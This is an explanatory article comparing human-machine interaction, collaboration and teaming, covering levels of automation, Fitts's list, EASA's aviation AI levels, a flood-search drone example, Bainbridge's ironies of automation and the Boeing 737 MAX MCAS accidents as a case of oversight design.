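# Human-machine interaction, collaboration and teaming: how the three relationships differ as automation grows more capable

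## What do automation, autonomy and human oversight mean?

Human-machine interaction (HMI) is, broadly, any exchange between a person and a machine. Engineers also use the term more narrowly, for a person operating or supervising a machine through an interface, as a crane driver does with levers and a screen. In human-machine collaboration (HMC), a person and a machine contribute to the same task or decision, and the person directs the work or decides. For example, a radiologist and a software program both read a scan, and the radiologist signs the report. In human-machine teaming (HMT), the two pursue a shared goal and depend on each other, the machine takes some initiative, and tasks can pass between them, as when a fighter pilot flies with a drone as wingman.

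Engineers, regulators and armed forces distinguish these terms differently. Under any of their definitions, the choice of relationship matters for safety because it determines who notices an error and who can stop it. The crane driver watches the load and lets go of the lever when it swings; if the driver misses the swing, probably nobody else will catch it. The radiologist has the software as a second reader, so either may catch what the other overlooked, though a wrong mark from the software can also mislead the radiologist. The drone is meant to fly itself, so the pilot cannot watch it all the time and may not know about a mistake until it is well under way.

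Human oversight means that a person can understand, monitor and intervene in a machine's work. Intervening means changing what the machine is doing, stopping it or taking over from it. A stop button gives very little oversight if the person beside it cannot tell when to press it.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation is a machine doing a task that a person could do, in a way its designers fixed in advance. For example, when a passenger presses a button in a lift, the lift goes predictably to that floor. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) puts an aircraft's autopilot in the same class. The pilot sets a heading and an altitude much as a passenger picks a floor.

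Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose its own actions within limits that people have set. Lyons and colleagues give the example of a warehouse cart that chooses its goals, plans where the stock should go and steers around people in its way, all within the job and limits the warehouse's owner has set. Autonomy in this sense has little to do with seeming human. The same paper contrasts the cart with Paro, a robot baby seal that people respond to warmly but that has no autonomy.

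Sophistication does not separate automation from autonomy either. An autopilot makes difficult stability decisions in bad conditions, and pilots readily trust it with their lives. Lyons and colleagues suggest that the same pilots would recoil at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted human wingman. The autopilot does a rigid job that pilots can easily verify, whereas relying on the drone requires them to give up control and believe that it will help when needed.

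The same paper concedes that the distinction between automation and autonomy lies "in the eye of the human beholder", because machines are deterministic and follow algorithms. A cart that looks autonomous to a visitor may be ordinary automation to the engineer who wrote its rules. This premise is weaker for systems built on large language models, whose output is usually partly random and can't be predicted in detail even by their makers. For oversight, it matters whether the person in charge can predict what the machine will do next. If they can, any surprise is a sign of a fault, but otherwise they have the much harder task of judging whether a surprising action is a fault or a good idea.

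A machine's abilities are also separate from the authority people give it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, grade AI agents by ability, from tools that follow rules to language-model agents that learn on their own and work with other agents. They recommend that even agents at the top of this scale leave fundamental goals and critical decisions to people.

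### Fitts's list

The first well-known attempt to divide work between people and machines dates from 1951, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control. The report contained eleven statements about what people and machines each do better, which engineers now call the Fitts list. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint the original in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, and a slightly shortened version follows.

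| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
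| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Taken literally, the list means automating whatever the machine does better and giving the person the rest, but Fitts and his nine co-authors recognised that cost, training and the upkeep of people's skills might also matter. They warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". That warning was justified, since an ordinary phone now stores more than anyone can remember, and software recognises faces and speech.

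De Winter and Dodou collect more than sixty years of complaints about the list. Critics say it leaves out fatigue, motivation and learning, tasks that both parties or neither do well, and the handing of tasks back and forth as conditions change. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two researchers on human error and complex systems, made a more basic objection in 2002 when they attacked the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work as it was. In Dekker's account, exploiting a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. He and Woods wanted designers to stop asking who does what and ask instead how automated systems could become "team players".

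De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They argue that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that machines get the jobs they do better than people. They think it works best for explaining decisions that designers have already made. They also cite a 1997 review which found that practitioners used the list, or some variant of it, more than any other technique.

The defence and the objection are compatible, because the list may predict fairly well which tasks machines will take over and still be a poor guide to safety. None of its eleven statements concerns checking, yet somebody has to notice when a machine fails at its task. In an essay on the ironies of automation, Bainbridge (1983) discussed the point that "even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks" need people to supervise, adjust and maintain them. She observed that the usual design leaves the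 operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The person's job therefore becomes supervision, and the list's comparison of abilities doesn't help in arranging that job.

### Levels and stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the sea floor without human help. The practical option was to let a computer run short stretches of the work while a person supervised.

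At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, T. L. Brooks was then developing a manipulator of this kind, called SUPERMAN. To have it take a nut off a bolt, the operator recorded a few positions of the arm and strung together commands to grip the nut, turn it half a circle and pull. The program repeated until the pull met less than a set force, which meant the nut was free. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick, or halt everything with a stop button.

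An arm like this is partly automated. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and they never meant their scale as guidance for designers. The scale has ten levels, and the quotations below use Gao and colleagues' wording.

At level 1 the computer "offers no assistance; the human must take all decisions and actions". At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". From level 7 upward it acts without consulting the person. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it "decides to" at level 9. At level 10 it "decides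 everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human".

The step from level 5 to level 6 looks small but is probably the most important one for safety. If the operator is called to the phone, a level 5 machine waits until the operator returns, which causes a delay, while a level 6 machine goes ahead with an action nobody has checked. From level 7 on, the person cannot prevent a given action and can at best learn of it in time to prevent the next.

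A single level of automation can't fully describe how people and machines divide work, because a machine may gather all the information but make none of the decisions. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action. Some critics, including Ben Shneiderman, also reject the idea that more automation must mean less human control.

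The system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft shows how this works. A presentation from NASA uses it as an illustration, with the four stages merged into two for simplicity. Spread over all four, the design choices look like this:

- **Information acquisition.** Sensors and radio signals pick up the surrounding traffic. The machine does nearly all of this in any version of the system.
- **Information analysis.** The display can show every aircraft nearby, which leaves the pilot to work out which one matters, or it can show only the one most likely to be a threat.
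- **Decision selection.** The system can offer possible manoeuvres, or it can call out "climb, climb".
- **Action.** The pilot can fly the climb, or the autopilot can.

A version that shows a single threat, commands a climb and leaves the flying to the pilot has a high level of automation in the first three stages and a low level in the fourth. If the software singles out the wrong aircraft, the pilot has nothing on the screen to check it against, even though by one common view the pilot is in charge because they are flying. With all the traffic on display, the pilot might have seen that a climb led towards another aircraft. Authority over the last stage is much less useful when the pilot cannot see an error made two stages earlier.

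### The human and the loop

People who write rules for machines more often talk about whether a human is in, on or out of the loop than about ten levels of automation. Bonnie Docherty used the loop distinction for weapons in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, and it has since spread well beyond weapons.

A human is *in the loop* when the machine needs that person's approval before each action. Level 5 is the clearest case. Engineers also use the phrase for people who correct a machine-learning system while it trains, and for simulators with a live person at the controls.

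A human is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can veto its actions, as at level 6. This protects people only if the person is paying attention and the machine acts slowly enough for them to stop it.

A human is *out of the loop* when they take no part in the machine's operation while it runs. People remain responsible because they chose the machine, set its limits and switched it on, but they cannot correct an error as it happens.

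All three describe the position a person holds, but whether the person can help from that position depends partly on how well they understand the situation. *Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For a pilot, noticing another aircraft on the display is only the first part; the pilot must also understand that it is converging and expect it to cross ahead within a minute. A person who lacks situation awareness when taking over from a machine in an emergency has to build it before acting, while the emergency continues.

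*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss a problem because no alarm sounded. A supervisor who approves every suggestion without reading it still meets the definition of a human in the loop.

### Licklider's partnership

Levels, stages and loops all describe how much a machine does and what is left for the person. The idea that the two might be partners is older than any of these schemes. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who became one of the founders of interactive computing, took as his model the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot feed without the tree. At the time, people had to work out a problem fully before handing it to a computer, then wait for the answer. Licklider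 imagined a commander directing a battle that way, who would state the problem today, see a programmer tomorrow and get twenty feet of printed numbers the following week, after the battle was over.

J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He admitted that this was a sample of one. He concluded that machines could do most of this preparatory work better, provided they could carry out the steps in an order nobody had foreseen.

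Licklider placed his partnership between two other arrangements. In one, the machine extends the human arm or eye, and the person supplies all the initiative. In the other, designers have tried and failed to automate everything, so the remaining operators do whatever could not feasibly be automated. He wrote that such people are there "more to help than to be helped", more than twenty years before Bainbridge made a similar point. In the partnership he wanted, people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the rare cases that no program covered. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data and do the routine work between decisions. He hoped a person could think with such a machine as with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own".

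Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, reads Licklider as envisioning a "co-equal" partner. He traces the teammate side of the current debate about AI to Licklider and the tool side to Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to amplify human intellect. Licklider's word "colleague" supports the co-equal reading, but his division of labour gave the computer a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant, and left the goals to people, "at least in the early years". He also expected machines eventually to outdo the brain in most of its functions, after a period of partnership that he thought might last ten years or five hundred.

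His symbiosis therefore combines the mutual dependence of a team with the human authority of a collaboration. Whether it counts as teaming or collaboration depends on whose definition one uses.

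## How do definitions of interaction, collaboration and teaming differ?

Some engineers don't distinguish interaction from collaboration. The Industrial Digital Twin Association's glossary defines *human-machine interaction* as "collaboration between users and technology", wording it takes from VDI/VDE 3850, a guideline from two German engineering associations. A note adds that collaboration is a synonym of interaction. By this definition, a passenger who presses a lift button is collaborating with the lift. Treating the two as synonyms does little harm when designing controls, which have to be usable whatever the relationship is called, but it doesn't help identify who will notice an error and who can stop it.

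Other definitions separate the terms, but they use different criteria, so the same machine can be a teammate under one definition and a tool under another.

### Dependence and initiative

Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), treat teaming as one kind of interaction. For them, interaction covers exchanges of any kind and complexity, with or without a goal. It becomes teamwork when people and machines work towards a shared goal, what each does and achieves depends to some degree on the other, and the machine has agency, meaning that it acts independently and sometimes without prompting.

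Verhagen and colleagues' diagram has no separate region for collaboration. Teaming overlaps with hybrid intelligence, which combines human and artificial intelligence for mostly mental work such as labelling data. Another region, human-centred AI, covers systems that strengthen people's abilities and leave them in control. An exoskeleton belongs in this region because it serves only its wearer's goals. They are describing current usage and do not endorse a single definition.

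One of their examples fits the conditions badly. They count firefighters who steer a robot by remote control as a human-machine team because putting out the fire and navigating depend on different members. The members do depend on each other, but a robot that only follows a remote control shows no initiative. The robots they mention elsewhere in the paper, which search for victims semi-autonomously, would meet both conditions. Readers who follow the remote-control example will call far more things teams than the stated conditions allow.

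*Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023) lists five defining elements of human-autonomy teaming, or teaming with an autonomous machine, from a 2022 review by Thomas O'Neill and colleagues. The machine has high agency, communicates, and conveys what it intends to do. The machine and the people develop a shared understanding of the work and depend on each other. The remote-controlled fire robot lacks high agency, and a program that offers advice only on request probably does too.

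Berretta and colleagues object that the review relies on levels of automation, which they consider too crude for complex work between people and machines. They also think the review's emphasis on what the machine can do obscures how team members support each other. The second objection seems more serious, because a machine can act very independently without helping its teammates.

Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) also set an upper limit on autonomy in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a policy guide from the British defence think tank RUSI and the American non-profit SCSP. They exclude full autonomy, in which people only design and start the system, because it lacks the interdependence that, in their view, defines both collaboration and teaming. A machine teammate therefore needs enough autonomy to contribute something unprompted, but not so much that it no longer needs the person.

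### Ladders of closeness

Many researchers arrange the terms as steps towards closer contact. Berretta and colleagues describe a common progression from coexistence through cooperation to collaboration, in which human and machine depend on each other more at each step. They place teaming at the top, as collaboration that involves social bonding as well as the greatest possible interdependence. The idea of bonding comes from psychology, which defines a team as a group of people who pursue a common goal and feel a sense of "us".

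This makes the person's feelings part of the definition. If two crews did identical work with identical machines, but only one felt some cohesion with its machine, only that crew would be a team. Bonding is also a poor sign of good teamwork, since people grow attached to the robot seal Paro without sharing any task with it. Berretta and colleagues quote other definitions that leave bonding out. One, by Cuevas and colleagues, requires only people and AI systems that need "collaboration and coordination" to complete a task. A radiologist using scan-reading software would meet it, and experimenters often use the word "team" even more loosely.

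Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a different paper that happens to share its main title with Verhagen's, rate each relationship on several scales at once:

| Relationship | Collaboration | Machine's autonomy | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-machine interaction | Low | Low | Decision-making |
| Human-machine collaboration | Medium | Medium | Active |
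| Human-machine teaming | High | Low to medium | High |
| Human-autonomy teaming | High | High | High |

They write that collaboration and autonomy both increase along this series, but in their table autonomy does not increase from collaboration to teaming. If the table is right, a machine in a team may be less autonomous than one in a collaboration, and teams differ from collaborations in how closely the human and machine work together. This is hard to reconcile with O'Neill's requirement of high agency, unless human-autonomy teaming is a special kind of teaming, as the table's last row suggests.

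Chen and colleagues also describe collaboration and teaming almost identically. People and machines pursue shared goals in both, and the description of teaming adds the words "partnership" and "communication". There is no threshold between medium and high, so two careful readers could put the same warehouse robot in different rows.

Robotics researchers often distinguish the three by physical space instead, which is easy to observe. *From caged robots to high-fives in robotics* (Sanfilippo, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes interaction mainly as a person sending commands to a robot, typically one inside a cage. In collaboration, the cage is removed and the person and robot share a space and exchange forces through physical contact, although people still see the robot as a tool. In teaming, the robot becomes a teammate with its own role.

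Protection from injury also changes as people and robots work more closely together. A cage keeps people safe by separating them from the robot, even if its software is faulty. Once they share a space, the robot has to keep within preset limits, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance. In a team, safety measures also have to cover the decisions that the person and robot make together, because poor judgement could lead to injury.

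*Human-machine Symbiosis* (Inga, Ruess and colleagues, 2021) defines another set of levels, for machines in physical contact with their users. In coexistence, people and machines share a workplace but do separate jobs. Cooperation adds a shared goal and some assistance, as when a hand-held drill displays the angle and depth of the hole. Collaboration adds continuous physical contact and roles that can shift during the work. The leading example is the exoskeleton, because wearer and machine continually adjust their effort to each other. Verhagen and colleagues would place an exoskeleton under human-centred AI, whereas Inga and colleagues consider it an advanced collaboration.

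They put symbiosis, in which neither side has superior control over the task, at the top of the ladder, but they still want the person to be able to switch the machine off. They warn that researchers don't define the terms on such ladders precisely or uniformly, and that some treat cooperation and collaboration as synonyms.

### Mental and physical work

Kaushal and colleagues distinguish the terms by the kind of work involved. They use human-machine collaboration for cognitive tasks, especially decision-making, and human-machine teaming for a wider range of complex tasks in physical spaces. By these definitions, a program that helps a staff officer compare battle plans is an example of collaboration, and a drone that scouts ahead of a patrol is an example of teaming. Kaushal and colleagues expect the most advanced applications to combine the two.

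They also define teaming by a feedback loop in which person and machine change each other's behaviour. In their example, operators send an uncrewed aircraft into contested airspace under set rules of engagement. The operators' control limits what the aircraft does, but the aircraft may classify targets without direct intervention, which can change what the operators decide next. They contrast this with artillery, whose effects an operator can normally predict, and which produces no behaviour or information of its own for the operator to consider.

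The contrast with artillery is useful for oversight because it depends on whether the person has to respond to something the machine came up with. The loop alone is a broad criterion, however. A car's satellite navigation changes where the driver turns, and a missed turn makes it plan a new route, so each changes the other's behaviour, but few people would call them a team.

Dividing by kind of work also separates cases that look alike. Planning software that volunteered an alternative plan and offered to check supply routes while the officer studied the terrain would behave much like a teammate, but it would count as collaboration because its work is purely mental. Verhagen and colleagues allow for teams that do mental work, physical work or both, so they could call the software a team member.

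### Authority in aviation

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, divides systems by authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Its March 2024 concept paper (Issue 02) gives guidance for aviation systems that include machine learning, ahead of binding rules. The paper uses "human-AI teaming" for all of Level 2, which includes cooperation (Level 2A) and collaboration (Level 2B). Collaboration is therefore one kind of teaming in this scheme, whereas on the ladders it is a step below teaming.

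| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Person's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Person, with better information | Person | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Person, with suggested options | Person | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Person, or machine under the person's direction | Machine, with the person able to step in | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Both, with the machine making some decisions itself | Both, with the person able to step in | Partial |
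| 3A, safeguarded automation | Machine | Machine | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Machine | Machine | None |

At EASA's Level 1A, the system organises information or uses it to make predictions. At Level 1B, it also helps the person choose, for example by suggesting a radio frequency that the pilot accepts or corrects. In EASA's overview, the person carries out every action at Level 1, but a later note allows some automatic action within the same level.

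At Level 2A the system can carry out a decision and sometimes make it. At the height where an aircraft must either land or climb away, the system may continue the landing, and the pilot may overrule it. EASA still counts the pilot's authority as full, because the pilot can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. In practice, the pilot has only seconds before touchdown, so that authority depends on the pilot paying attention.

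At Level 2B the machine makes some decisions with relative independence. The person can still intervene in every action but no longer directs every decision. EASA expects the person and machine to work towards a predefined shared goal, communicate, share an awareness of the situation, and change their strategy and division of tasks in real time. EASA notes that a machine has only a representation of the situation, and uses the term "shared awareness" for ease of reading. One example is a virtual co-pilot that discusses changes of plan with the pilot in ordinary language on an aircraft with a reduced crew.

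The clearest practical difference between 2A and 2B is how tasks are divided. At both levels, the designer fixes which tasks the system may ever take on. At 2A the designer also decides in advance when the system handles each one, while at 2B this can change during the flight. At any given moment, a task is assigned to either the person or the machine, never both.

EASA illustrates Level 2B with a descent. The goal is to manage the flight profile, and the immediate task is to descend. The system controls speed with the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim without touching the throttle. Since lowering the nose makes an aircraft speed up, the system has to respond to what the pilot does, and the two depend on each other throughout.

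However, the example does not show what distinguishes 2B, because no task passes between the pilot and the system. A designer could fix the same division of tasks in advance, which would point to 2A. The difference would appear if, say, a warning light distracted the pilot and the system offered to take over the trim as well.

At Level 3A, the person can override the machine only when safety requires it, after an alert. In EASA's example, an operator supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight when an alarm sounds. At Level 3B, no person takes part.

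An EASA level, unlike Sheridan and Verplank's levels, does not change while the system runs. Each system gets a single level, the highest it can reach, and an applicant unsure between two levels must assume the higher one. This is sensible for deciding how much evidence of safety to require, but the level is a poor guide to what the pilot is doing at a particular moment, because a 2B system may spend most of a flight only displaying information.

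EASA has since begun to revise the scheme, publishing a draft, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 with comments due by 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) labels Level 2 "human-AI cooperation and collaboration", without the word teaming, and says the draft now explores Level 3, where the person may be present only remotely or not at all. A paper by EASA (2026) for a September conference of aviation authorities also lists a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or feeding into a decision.

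According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, EASA now uses "human-AI teaming" to mean only Level 2B. If the final version keeps that usage, cooperation will no longer count as teaming, and EASA's definition will be closer to that of Verhagen and colleagues.

### One drone under five definitions

Suppose a fire service has a drone that looks for people stranded by a flood. At first, an operator flies it by joystick and watches the video. After a software update, it also marks shapes that may be survivors, and the operator decides whether to send a boat. After a second update, it chooses which areas to search, flies there itself and proposes swapping tasks. For example, it may propose that the operator judge a faint heat signal on a roof while it takes over mapping the passable streets. The operator can overrule any of its choices.

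| Definition | Joystick | Marks survivors | Chooses areas and proposes swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDI/VDE 3850 | Interaction, also called collaboration | The same | The same |
| Verhagen and colleagues | Interaction | Interaction, perhaps teaming | Teaming |
| Berretta and colleagues | Interaction | Cooperation or collaboration | Collaboration, or teaming if the crew bonds with the drone |
| Kaushal and colleagues | Neither collaboration nor teaming | Teaming, with some collaboration | Teaming, with some collaboration |
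| EASA, Issue 02 | No level, if it contains no machine learning | Level 1, assistance | Level 2B, collaboration within teaming |

The definitions differ most on the drone that marks survivors. Kaushal and colleagues' definition makes it part of a team, because it independently generates information that changes what the operator does, much like the aircraft in their own example that classifies targets. EASA's definition makes it an assistant, because the operator makes every decision. Under Verhagen and colleagues' conditions it is a borderline case, since it offers information unprompted but does nothing else by itself. A fire chief who reads "human-machine teaming" in a brochure therefore can't tell whether the drone will only draw boxes on a video or fly off to search the next street.

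The definitions come closer to agreeing on the joystick drone, although Verhagen and colleagues' remote-controlled fire robot would suggest teaming here too. The table's first column also describes the drone before its updates. If the operator takes the joystick for an hour after the second update, EASA's classification will remain 2B, even though the relationship during that hour is the same as it was at the start.

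The most capable version of the drone looks like teaming under most of the schemes, but staffing alone could change its EASA classification. If the fire service gives one operator six of these drones, and the operator can step in only when an alarm sounds, the system moves to Level 3A and no longer counts as teaming. On Berretta and colleagues' ladder, the crew's feelings towards the drone could determine whether they count as a team. Sanfilippo and colleagues' ladder fits the drone poorly at every stage because the drone never exchanges forces with its operator.

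### Four tests for a team

Most of these disagreements come from writers giving different weight to a few features. Four of these features make up human-machine teaming: a shared goal, mutual dependence, some initiative from the machine, and tasks that can be reassigned during the work. An observer can look for each one separately.

Goals are the hardest of the four to observe, since a machine has a goal only in the sense that its designers or users gave it one. A practical check is to see what the machine does when its instructions no longer serve their purpose. Suppose the drone is searching a district and receives information that everyone there has left. If it moves on to another district, it is working towards finding survivors, as the operator is, but if it finishes its search pattern, it is only carrying out an order. EASA similarly distinguishes cooperation, in which the machine helps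 a person reach that person's own goal, from pursuing a shared goal.

Each side has to depend on the other. The operator needs the drone to see the far side of the river, but that only makes the drone a useful tool. The drone must also need something from the operator to do its own part well, such as a judgement on an unclear heat signal.

A machine shows initiative when it does something useful, within its limits, that nobody asked for at that moment. A drone that chooses the next search area is an example. Marking a shape on the video is a weaker example, because the drone treats every frame the same way and leaves the next step to the operator.

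In a team, tasks must be able to move between the human and the machine in both directions while the work goes on. The drone, for example, must be able to take over the mapping as well as give up the flying. An operator who takes the controls in an emergency is only intervening, which almost any machine with a manual mode allows.

By these tests, flying the drone by joystick is human-machine interaction in the narrow sense. Working with the drone that marks survivors is collaboration, because the drone contributes to a decision that the operator makes. The version that proposes swaps is a teammate, regardless of how the crew feels about it. It does not have to be the operator's equal, though researchers disagree about whether machine teammates should be. The operator can overrule any of its choices and still be in a team with it, provided there is time to notice a bad one.

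## Human-machine interaction: where is it used, and how does the operator intervene?

*From Human Computer Interaction to Human Systems Migration* (Weiser, Preutenborbeck and colleagues, 2025) describes human-machine interaction in the narrow sense as a machine only carrying out a person's orders, through an interface that stays much the same. Pilots work this way with an autopilot, as do control-room operators in refineries and power stations, where automatic controllers hold temperatures and pressures steady, and drivers whose cars control their own speed and distance from the car ahead.

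*History and Future of Human-Automation Interaction* (Janssen, Donker and colleagues, 2019) reviewed fifty years of articles in one journal and found that automation had spread to tasks where time is short or lives are at stake, and to users who are not professionals. Partly automated cars are an example of both. Pilots and control-room operators train to work with automation, but most drivers get no training in their car's automation.

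### The control cycle

Engineers call this way of working supervisory control. The operator sets a target, monitors the machine, detects and diagnoses any departure from the target and, if necessary, overrides the machine. For example, an operator at a chemical plant sets a reactor's target temperature to 180°C, and an automatic controller adjusts the flow of cooling water to hold that temperature.

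At this first step the interface has to show the target, the actual temperature and the mode (whether the controller or a person is working the valve). If a colleague has switched the valve to manual and the screen doesn't show this clearly, the operator will wait for the controller to make a correction that it won't make. Weiser and colleagues describe a similar danger for drivers who move to a less automated car. Someone used to automatic braking may brake too late because they expect the car to do it.

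People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working, so Bainbridge recommended "alarms on alarms" where necessary.

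A good controller can also hide a fault. If the reactor's cooling pipes slowly clog, the controller opens the valve wider and the temperature stays at 180°C. The temperature starts to climb only once the valve is fully open, when the operator has no cooling left in reserve. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual movements like the valve's, and to fail obviously. An alarm on the valve's position would warn the operator while there is still time to clean the pipes.

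An operator needs more than an alarm to diagnose a fault, because one fault can set off many alarms. In 2009 an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic after its airspeed probes became blocked. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the American accident investigators at the NTSB, failure messages appeared one after another. The French investigators concluded that these messages had not let the crew diagnose the problem quickly or connect it with the right procedure. American rules require cockpit alerts to be understandable even when several appear at once.

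The last step needs a control that disconnects the automation and a process that is safe afterwards. Bainbridge thought that a process which is simple and cheap to shut down should shut itself down. An aircraft in flight has to stay under control, so the pilot must fly it after switching the automation off. She also thought that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

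### Bainbridge's ironies

The central irony in her essay is that designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, yet leave those operators the rare, difficult cases.

Without practice, operators lose the skill to take over from an automatic controller. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An expert who has spent years watching a controller may perform like a novice when it fails. The failure is also likely to require unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than before.

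Knowledge fades in a similar way, and operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

If a plant uses a computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that where people must check the details, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient.

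Her remedies mostly involved practice. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or train on simulators if that was impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to also teach general strategies. She suspected that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, might need the most spending on training.

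The essay relies on other people's studies, many of them small, and concerns the cases that automation does not handle. A plant can therefore become safer overall while its remaining emergencies become harder to handle. This is worthwhile only if designers plan for those emergencies. Two airliner crashes showed what can happen when designers rely on an operator without checking what that operator will do.

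### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's official report on the first crash, Boeing needed MCAS partly so that the MAX would handle like its predecessor and its pilots would need no simulator training.

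The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air aircraft. The replacement, which a repair company had probably miscalibrated, read about 21 degrees too high.

On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column shook continuously to warn of a stall that wasn't happening. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. Pilots can adjust, or trim, the stabiliser with a switch on the control wheel. Each time this crew trimmed the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again about five seconds later.

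The crew took 3 minutes 40 seconds and twelve activations to work out how to respond, with help from a third pilot who was travelling with them and noticed the aircraft diving. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and the crew trimmed by turning a wheel by hand until they landed. The captain still thought that an older trim function had run the wrong way. His report and log entry did not mention the shaking column or the cutout switches.

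A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning as flight 610. The NTSB counted more than twenty automatic nose-down commands in about six minutes. The captain countered them with the trim switch while the first officer, who had needed more than a minute to find the right checklist, worked through the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The first officer trimmed too little, and near the end he was pulling on the column with about 100 pounds of force, when regulations allow 75. The aircraft hit the sea a minute after the handover, killing all 189 people on board.

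Nobody had told either crew that MCAS existed. In 2016 Boeing had proposed leaving it out of the pilots' manual, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background and that pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The previous 737 had an alert that the two angle sensors disagreed, but on the MAX it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

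Boeing's safety assessment relied on assumptions about pilots that FAA guidance allowed. KNKT compared them with what the flight recorders showed:

| Assumed reaction | Actual reaction on the two Lion Air flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise that the stabiliser is moving by itself | They felt the column grow heavier, but the shaking column may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning |
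| They respond within three seconds | Flight 610's captain pulled back in under two seconds, but used the trim switch only after ten seconds the first time and eight the second |
| They trim away the extra force | Both crews did so inconsistently |
| They follow the memorised runaway-stabiliser procedure | One crew did after 3 minutes 40 seconds, the other never did |

The captain quickly and sensibly pulled back on the column, which on a 737 normally interrupts an electric nose-down command, but Boeing had disabled that feature while MCAS was operating. The fault also didn't look like a typical runaway stabiliser, which keeps moving, because MCAS stopped when the pilots trimmed and then started again.

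The assumed pilot reactions also helped to justify relying on a single sensor. Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, partly because pilots would correct it. KNKT noted that the next class up, "hazardous", allows a failure chance of only one in ten million, which generally requires comparing two sensors. Boeing's simulator trials moved the stabiliser without simulating the false sensor reading, so the test pilots never faced the shaking column and conflicting instruments that the false reading would cause. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than one, because pilots would trim each one away.

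After the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the fault and required pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them set for the rest of the flight. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators elsewhere, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but required no formal training.

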